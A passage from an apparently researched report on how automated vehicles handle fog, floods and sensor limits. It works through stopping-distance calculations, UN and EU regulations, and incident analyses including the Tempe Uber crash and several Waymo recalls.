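v = √(b(a + b)t² + 2bd) − (a + b)t

With the same values as before (a response time t of 1 s, acceleration a of 2 m/s² during that time, and braking b of 5 m/s²), a reliable range of 50 m allows a speed of about 58 km/h, and a range of 100 m allows about 91 km/h. A wet road lowers both speeds.

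| Reliable perception range | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Very slippery road (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 41 km/h | 37 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 m | 58 km/h | 53 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 100 m | 91 km/h | 82 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 150 m | 116 km/h | 104 km/h | 83 km/h |

A "reliable" range is the distance at which the vehicle almost always detects a given obstacle, not the visibility that a fog meter measures. In the earlier example of fog with 50 m visibility, the lidar's range of 31 m allows about 42 km/h, while the radar's 193 m would allow 134 km/h. The vehicle may drive at the higher speed only if the radar alone can reliably detect a stopped lorry or a pedestrian, which is doubtful.

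*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, is less cautious about how fast a car may travel for a given detection range. It requires a forward range of at least 50 m for a top speed of 70 km/h and 90 m for 100 km/h, also assuming braking at 5 m/s². Braking alone takes about 38 m and 77 m, which leaves the car roughly half a second to react. If a car at 100 km/h with 90 m of range took a full second to react, it would hit a stationary object at about 44 km/h, unless it braked harder than 5 m/s², which the regulation allows in an emergency.

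These ranges are minimums for approval. On the road, the system must also adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can stop behind a stationary vehicle.

### Slowing down

A car that slows from 100 to 58 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs about six seconds and 128 m. If its sensing range drops to 50 m at the edge of a fog bank, it must begin slowing 128 m before the edge, and earlier still if its instrument averages readings. Braking at 4 m/s² halves the distance to 64 m but gives the driver behind less time to respond.

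Fog that thickens gradually is much easier to handle than sudden fog. If the perception range shrinks from 100 to 50 m over ten seconds, a car travelling at the permitted speed can stay within the limit by braking at an average of 0.9 m/s². If the range shrinks that much in two seconds, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

A slow car in fast traffic is an obstacle to the drivers behind it. Near Duluth, drivers averaged about 100 km/h even when visibility was 54 m or less. Suppose a driver at that speed first sees the automated car from 50 m behind, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². If the automated car is travelling at 58 km/h, the driver can match its speed after closing about 25 m of the gap. If it is travelling below about 36 km/h, the driver will hit it. Slowing is therefore a good response to moderate fog, but in dense fog a car that slows enough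 to avoid obstacles ahead may be hit from behind.

### Stopping in fog

A minimal risk manoeuvre removes the danger of hitting something but leaves a stationary vehicle on the road. In the same example, the driver behind would hit a stopped car at about 84 km/h. Hazard lights, which the United Nations regulation requires from the start of the manoeuvre, might be visible from farther away than the car's body, but a driver still has to recognise that the lights are not moving.

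The danger depends on where the vehicle stops. Under the regulation, a system that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane, and its top speed may not exceed 60 km/h. Faster systems must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place, but fog can prevent this. Before changing lanes, the car must determine whether this would force an approaching vehicle to brake too hard. If it detects no vehicle, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond its rearward detection range, at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit.

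If the limit is 130 km/h and the car has slowed to 58 km/h, the assumed vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h. With the permitted braking of 3.7 m/s², it would need a gap of more than 100 m to slow to the car's speed without hitting it. A car in the middle lane whose rear sensors reach only 50 m in the fog would have to stay in that lane. The vehicle assumed on a hard shoulder is slower (at most 80 km/h), so a car already in the lane beside the shoulder has a much better chance of getting off the road.

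The regulation also limits braking during the manoeuvre to about 4 m/s², except briefly or after a severe failure. This protects vehicles behind, but a car whose sensing range has fallen below its stopping distance may need to brake harder to avoid hitting something ahead.

### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 system can ask the driver to take over. For a known event, such as the end of the motorway, the United Nations regulation requires the request to come early enough that the car could stop before reaching it if the driver did nothing. The regulation lists bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, for which the request need only come "upon detection", so the driver's warning time depends on how early the car detects the weather.

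If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. A car at 60 km/h covers 167 m in that time and another 35 m while stopping at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the total is about 524 m. The car must drive itself over this distance in the conditions that prompted the request, so while it waits it should slow to a speed that suits its remaining sensor range, which the regulation permits.

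The driver may have been watching a film on the car's display, which switches off when the system starts asking the driver to take over. The system must have recent evidence that the driver is available, from at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movements of the head or body. These signs indicate that the driver is awake, but not that the driver knows where the surrounding vehicles are. In dense fog, the driver may also see no better than the cameras, and the request may come too late, as some warnings did in the Tesla crashes described earlier.

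At Level 4, there may be nobody to take over. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues therefore gave every hazard in their SPIDER analysis the worst rating for controllability.

### Five robotaxis in San Francisco fog

Shortly before 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, five driverless Waymo cars stopped in fog on a residential street in San Francisco. Four were in the first lane and the fifth straddled the centre lane, according to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*. Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF* reports that other drivers had to steer around them. One resident flashed his headlights at the Waymos, then got out of his car to investigate and was on foot in the foggy road.

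Waymo had described its cars' visibility estimates the year before. If such an estimate prompted the stops, the measurement worked and the problem was where the cars stopped. The incident does not show whether they needed to stop, which depends on how far they could still detect obstacles and how slowly they could have continued.

The five cars that stopped together also show that stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe for a fleet. Cars with the same software and limit will tend to stop at the same time when fog covers a district. A power cut in December 2025 had a similar effect across San Francisco, when Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic after traffic signals and mobile networks failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could cause obstructions in a natural disaster.

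Some stoppages on foggy days have causes other than fog. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, describes long lines of stalled Waymo cars blocking buses on a foggy Fourth of July. Holiday traffic is at least as plausible a cause as the fog.

Waymo's pauses in November 2026 show the value of acting earlier, although they were for storms rather than fog. On 18 November, the company suspended its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it announced a pause across the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Keeping cars off the road in advance avoids the dangers of slowing, stopping and handing over, but riders lose the service. This works for a storm forecast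 across a region but is harder to use for a patch of fog on one street, where Waymo's fog map would be more useful than a regional forecast.

### Where to set the limit

A strict limit stops vehicles in fog they could have handled, while a lax one lets them continue when their sensors cannot detect far enough ahead. The right limit depends on how harmful each mistake is. If continuing in conditions that are too poor causes, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should stop as soon as the chance that conditions are too poor exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If an unnecessary stop is ten times as harmful, as it might be in a motorway lane, this threshold rises to about 1 in 100. The limit should therefore be stricter for pulling into a car park than for stopping in a traffic lane.

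The visibility limit below which a vehicle stops needs an additional margin for measurement error. Suppose a vehicle needs 100 m of visibility at its current speed, and its readings have a standard deviation of 10%, like those of the best forward-scatter meters. If the limit is also 100 m, the vehicle will continue after 13% of readings when the true visibility is only 90 m, and after half of them when it is 100 m. Raising the limit to 123 m reduces the share at 100 m to 1%, but the vehicle will then usually stop at visibilities between 100 and 123 m, where it could have driven safely.

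Readings near the limit can also make a system switch back and forth. In the last example, with a limit of 100 m and one independent reading a second, a vehicle in fog with exactly 100 m of visibility would change its decision about 30 times a minute. Engineers usually prevent this by using two limits, a method called hysteresis. If the vehicle stops below 100 m but restarts only above 130 m, a false signal to restart would occur about once every 12 minutes. Requiring several consecutive readings above 130 m would make false signals even rarer.

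Reducing speed gradually largely avoids the problem. At a range of about 100 m, a 10% error changes the permitted speed by only about 6 km/h, but near a stopping limit the same error can determine whether the vehicle drives or stops. A sensible design would therefore slow the vehicle continuously as its range shrinks and stop it only when no useful speed is safe.

The European Commission's rules on automated parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), allow a vehicle to continue if it only appears to have left its operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a brief positioning error, and has confirmed that it is still inside. That is reasonable in a car park, where the top speed is 30 km/h, but at 100 km/h a vehicle would travel 56 m while waiting two seconds for a second fog reading.

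### What the rules require

The United Nations lane-keeping regulation requires the system to detect environmental conditions that shorten its detection range and to compensate for them, for example by refusing to switch on, handing back control or slowing down. The system must also check itself continuously, for instance by confirming that, since the car started, it has detected an object at least as far away as its declared range. That particular check would not reveal a loss of range when the car later enters fog, because the earlier detection would still satisfy it.

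The regulation requires "a sensing system" and sets its minimum range, but does not name cameras, lidar, radar or a fog meter. The clause closest to requiring sensor diversity states that a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event". A second type of sensor is one way to meet this aim, but a manufacturer may propose another and must convince the approval body that it is safe.

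For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is more explicit about weather. The system must recognise the conditions of its ODD, including rain, snow, light intensity and "Fog, mist". It must respond when a condition is no longer met and be able to anticipate leaving the ODD. But the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, so the system must recognise fog, but the regulation sets no minimum visibility. The manufacturer must describe the vehicle's sensors in its application, though the performance requirements do not prescribe any sensor type.

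Under the same regulation, a vehicle that reaches the boundary of its ODD must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest possible place. It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The manufacturer's choice of boundary therefore affects whether the vehicle can slow down or has to stop. A vehicle whose ODD ends at a visibility of 200 m must stop when fog reduces visibility to that level, even if it could continue safely at 50 km/h. Extending the ODD to 50 m would let it slow down gradually first, but the manufacturer would have to show that it drives safely in the denser fog.

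*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describe an approach that relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits rare conditions like dense fog, which a short track test covers poorly, and would normally leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. It also depends heavily on how critically authorities examine the manufacturer's evidence.

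The UN working group has been revising its guidance on applying the new rules, including when a system counts as operating outside its ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a system should cancel a handover and stop safely if the user is not fit to drive. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal for an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which could cover many robotaxis stopping at once.

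California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules, outlined in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a safety case covering hardware, software and operations, and at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or its operation in certain weather, when public safety requires it. The outline includes no requirement for a particular sensor.

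California now requires companies to report vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled, and has expanded collision reporting. If the reports also include visibility, they could help show whether a company has set its fog limit well. Many immobilisations in light fog would suggest that the limit is too strict, and collisions or hard braking in dense fog that it is too lax. The European and UN lane-keeping rules require vehicles to record when a minimal risk manoeuvre starts but not the visibility they measured, so an investigator who knows when a car began to stop may still be unable to tell whether it should have begun sooner.

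## Failures of vehicles that carry cameras, lidar and radar

Cars with cameras, lidar and radar still crash, and their failures show the limits of sensor diversity. Sometimes no sensor detects the object. In other cases, the sensors detect it but the software misclassifies it or wrongly predicts its path, or the software interprets the scene correctly but chooses the wrong action. Adding another type of sensor helps mainly with undetected objects. Accident investigations and recall filings sometimes give enough detail to distinguish these failures.

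### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its driving system recorded no sensor fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

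| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her. The system labelled her a vehicle and estimated her speed. |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected her as an unknown object. The system treated her as new and predicted that she would stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 s | The system labelled her a bicycle and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane. |
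| 1.5 s | The label returned to "other". She was now partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and withheld braking. |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. |

The car was doing 44 mph and was about 110 m away when the radar detected her. The stopping formula used earlier gives 68 m for that speed on a dry road, so detection came in time. Sensor diversity probably deserves the credit, because she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, some 40 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the most the system allowed itself, takes 28 m from that speed. A car that relied on the video would have had little more than half a second to react. (Software might have found her earlier than a viewer does, and investigators at the site could see considerably farther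 than a dashboard video suggested.)

The software made poor use of this early warning. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. When the lidar took over from the radar, the system could also no longer determine her speed, although the radar had estimated it 0.4 seconds before. The system never labelled her a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is an inadequate specification in ISO 21448's terms.

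Uber included the one-second braking delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to intervene. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would still have left an impact speed above 30 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph. The four seconds of wrong predictions before the delay mattered more.

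Two types of sensor had already detected the pedestrian, so a third would almost certainly not have helped, and there was no fog or wetness for an instrument to measure. Better software very probably would have helped. Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew, the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different unexpected situation.

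A separate braking channel might also have saved the pedestrian. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake used a radar and a camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency brake active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. This supports letting a second channel brake on its own, even when it adds no new type of sensor.

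The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators also contributed.

### A pole, then gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car had no passengers, and no one was injured. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which contains Waymo's account, such a collision could happen only when the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

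Waymo's filing does not define the score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. The car must have detected the pole to score it, so this was a misjudgement. The company changed the software and the map on 672 cars but did not change the sensors. An earlier recall, of 444 cars in February 2024, also followed a misjudgement, in which the software wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move. This led to two minor collisions, Lincoln Daily News reported.

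Of Waymo's recalls, the one for collisions with gates and chains comes closest to a failure of detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, but does not say how many had each cause.

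Chains are hard to detect because they are thin. At 20 m, lidar beams 0.2° apart are 7 cm apart, so a chain 2 cm thick can hang between two of them for much of its length. A lidar with more closely spaced beams could therefore have helped with some chains. Radar may detect the metal but filter out the echo along with those from other stationary objects. Gates are much larger, and NHTSA noted that several of Waymo's collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver should avoid. Those collisions seem more likely to have resulted from a failure to recognize the object than from a lack of sensor signal.

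Waymo again changed only the software and states that the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no rate in the filing. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, during the update's seven-week rollout, and it is unclear whether that car had already received it.

NHTSA closed its wider investigation of Waymo in July 2025 and cited both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives a final count of 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury.

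### Flooded roads in 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,791 cars, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. It appears to be the same car that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio, as reported in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The car had enough information to stop, so the main failure was its decision to slow down and continue.

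As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This approach fell short in Atlanta a month later. Waymo told AJC (2026) that streets flooded on 20 May before the authorities had issued a flash flood advisory. A videographer for the newspaper was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times. She said it entered the water at normal speed the second time. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

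This car drove into the water at normal speed, unlike the car in the April event, which slowed. Its speed suggests that it either did not detect the water or classified it as harmless. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026) reports that the company was working on its software for detecting flooded roads, which also suggests that detection was part of the problem.

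Waymo said it had tracked the November storm that halted its San Francisco service, described in the previous section, and had reduced its fleet in advance. At least two cars still stopped in floodwater before the full pause at about 11 am (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). A forecast of heavy rain in a city may not show which junctions will flood.

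### Would a water sensor have helped?

Leggett (2026), in *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk*, calls extreme weather a material risk for robotaxi companies. Whether a new instrument would reduce flood risk depends on its location and what it measures.

The road-surface sensors described earlier are poorly suited to detecting floods. The in-road sensor measures water up to 4 mm deep, so it could show that a road is wet but not that it is under half a metre of water. A wheel-arch sensor would react only once the car was in the water. The stopping formula, which assumes that the car keeps accelerating until it brakes, gives a stopping distance of about 68 m at 40 mph on a wet road (19 m before braking and 49 m during it). The car could be deep in the flood by the time it stopped.

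A depth sensor on the car has the same weakness at speed but could work when the car is moving very slowly. A car at 10 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 3.7 m. On a 5% downhill slope, the water there would be about 19 cm deeper than where the sensor triggered the stop. The car would have to start braking at a very shallow reading and then back out. Besides the depth, a current can push a car sideways, and floodwater can hide a washed-out road.

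Software might estimate the depth of water ahead with the sensors the car already has. Still water is level, so a car that can find the waterline and has an accurate map of the dry road's height can calculate the depth from the difference in height. The Ingolstadt tests found that puddles deflect lidar beams away from the sensor, so a patch of road with no lidar echoes could help to locate the waterline. This method would not work in fast-flowing water or where the road surface had changed since it was mapped.

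Gauges at underpasses and other low points look more promising, because water tends to collect in the same places, whereas a patch of fog can form between two weather stations. A gauge would also detect water from a burst main, which a weather forecast would not predict. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how its cars would handle flooding that weather had not caused. A gauge might well have helped under the Atlanta bridge, but it would have made no difference in April unless Waymo had also changed the rule that let a car drive into water it had already detected.

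### Closed lanes and a school bus

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, and seven that passed between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. All 13 cars carried the full set of sensors, and cars with the same software made the same mistake.

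Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways and the company withdrew from freeways in every market. Nothing in these accounts points to conflicting sensors, so the withdrawal does not support Musk's claim that such conflicts keep Waymo off highways. It does show that a software update can fail even if different software would, in principle, have helped.

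An encounter with a school bus is a clearer case of a vehicle perceiving adequately but acting wrongly. According to NHTSA, the Waymo stopped for the bus, then drove around its front and past the extended stop arm while students were getting off. The car had plainly detected the bus, since it stopped and then steered around it.

### Which remedy would have helped

These judgements are most certain for Tempe, where investigators had data at intervals of less than a second, and least certain for the gates and the Atlanta flood.

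| Incident | What failed | Another type of sensor | Condition-measuring instrument | Different software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Judgement, then action | Almost certainly not | No | Very probably |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Judgement | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Detection or judgement | Possibly, for chains | No | Probably |
| Flood, April 2026 | Action | Probably not | Only if the car obeyed it | Very probably |
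| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Detection or judgement | Possibly | Possibly, as a roadside gauge | Probably |
| Closed lanes, 2026 | Judgement or action | Probably not | No | Probably, though one update was not enough |
| School bus, 2025 | Action | No | No | Very probably |

The incidents in the table cannot show whether extra sensors achieve much or little, because recalls and investigations start from failures. If lidar had detected a thousand pedestrians whom the cameras missed, those detections would not appear in recall filings. If sensor diversity had removed most failures of detection, the remaining failures would mainly be of judgement and action, but the same pattern would appear if cameras alone had been enough.

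### Comparing crash rates

Crash rates account for the miles driven without a crash, which recall filings leave out. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. But the 95% figure compares Waymo with people, who sometimes speed, drive drunk or look at their phones. A computer avoids much of that risk whatever sensors it uses, so the comparison doesn't show how much Waymo's sensors contribute.

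The figure also covers only serious crashes. The pole collision, the 16 gate and chain collisions and the closed-lane incidents in October and November injured nobody, so they would hardly affect the figure. A company can have a very low rate of serious crashes and still have a recurring fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

To measure how much the sensors affect crash rates, researchers would need to compare Waymo with camera-only cars such as Teslas, but the two differ in much more than sensors. Road type alone can produce a large gap. If two equally safe fleets each had one crash per million miles on freeways and five on city streets, the fleet that drove 80% of its miles on freeways would average 1.8 crashes per million miles, while the fleet that drove 20% there would average 4.2. Waymo's mix of roads changed when it stopped driving on freeways in November 2026, so even its own rates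 before and after that date are not directly comparable.

Tesla's FSD also differs from a driverless Waymo in having a human supervisor, so its crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. A driver who brakes in time keeps a perception failure out of the crash statistics, while one who has stopped paying attention can worsen the outcome.

Crash totals also depend on reporting. Waymo owns its fleet and can examine every car, while Tesla told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify all crashes with FSD engaged. Before 16 June 2025, the US rule for reporting crashes of automated vehicles covered any physical contact. Its thresholds are now closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police, so a count from early 2025 includes minor contacts that a count from 2026 may leave out.

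An overall crash rate is an especially poor measure of how well the remedies examined here work in bad weather. Waymo suspends service in some storms, so its record excludes some of the worst conditions. Thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of driving, by the estimate given earlier. If a crash were 50 times as likely per hour in such fog, about 0.5% of crashes would happen in it. A radar that prevented all of them would lower the overall rate by about 0.5%, far too little to notice when comparing two fleets with different roads and software.

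A small camera-only fleet would also drive too few miles to establish how safe it is. If it drove one million miles without a serious crash, its true rate could still be as high as three per million miles at 95% confidence. If human drivers had 0.2 serious crashes per million miles (an invented figure), the fleet could be far safer than they are or up to 15 times as dangerous.

### The strongest reading on each side

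Supporters of sensor diversity can cite the way the cars fail as evidence. In Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian 3.6 seconds before she appeared in the camera's video. Most of Waymo's filings describe objects or water that the car had detected, or leave unclear whether it had. In many of Tesla's poor-visibility crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. One would expect this difference if extra sensors mainly prevent missed detections. However, the comparison is uneven because NHTSA selected the Tesla crashes for poor visibility, while Waymo's recalls arose in other ways.

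Engineers can fix software and radar faults in multi-sensor cars, but no software can recover an obstacle that left no usable signal in the camera. Supporters of cameras alone can argue that software caused most of the known failures of multi-sensor cars, and that extra sensors made the software harder to get right. They can add that Waymo's low rate of serious crashes may be due as much to its maps, weather limits and cautious driving as to lidar. Uber's system, for example, lost the pedestrian's speed when it switched from radar to lidar, and clashing radar frequencies were part of the reason a working emergency brake was kept switched off. Uber fixed both faults within months by keeping an object's history when its label changed and moving its radars to another frequency.

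Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing, for every crash, when each sensor first detected the object, when the software recognised the danger and when the car began to brake. The NTSB obtained this sequence for one fatal crash, in Tempe. The same data for a few hundred crashes, along with the visibility at the time, from both camera-only and multi-sensor fleets, would show how often another sensor could have made a difference.
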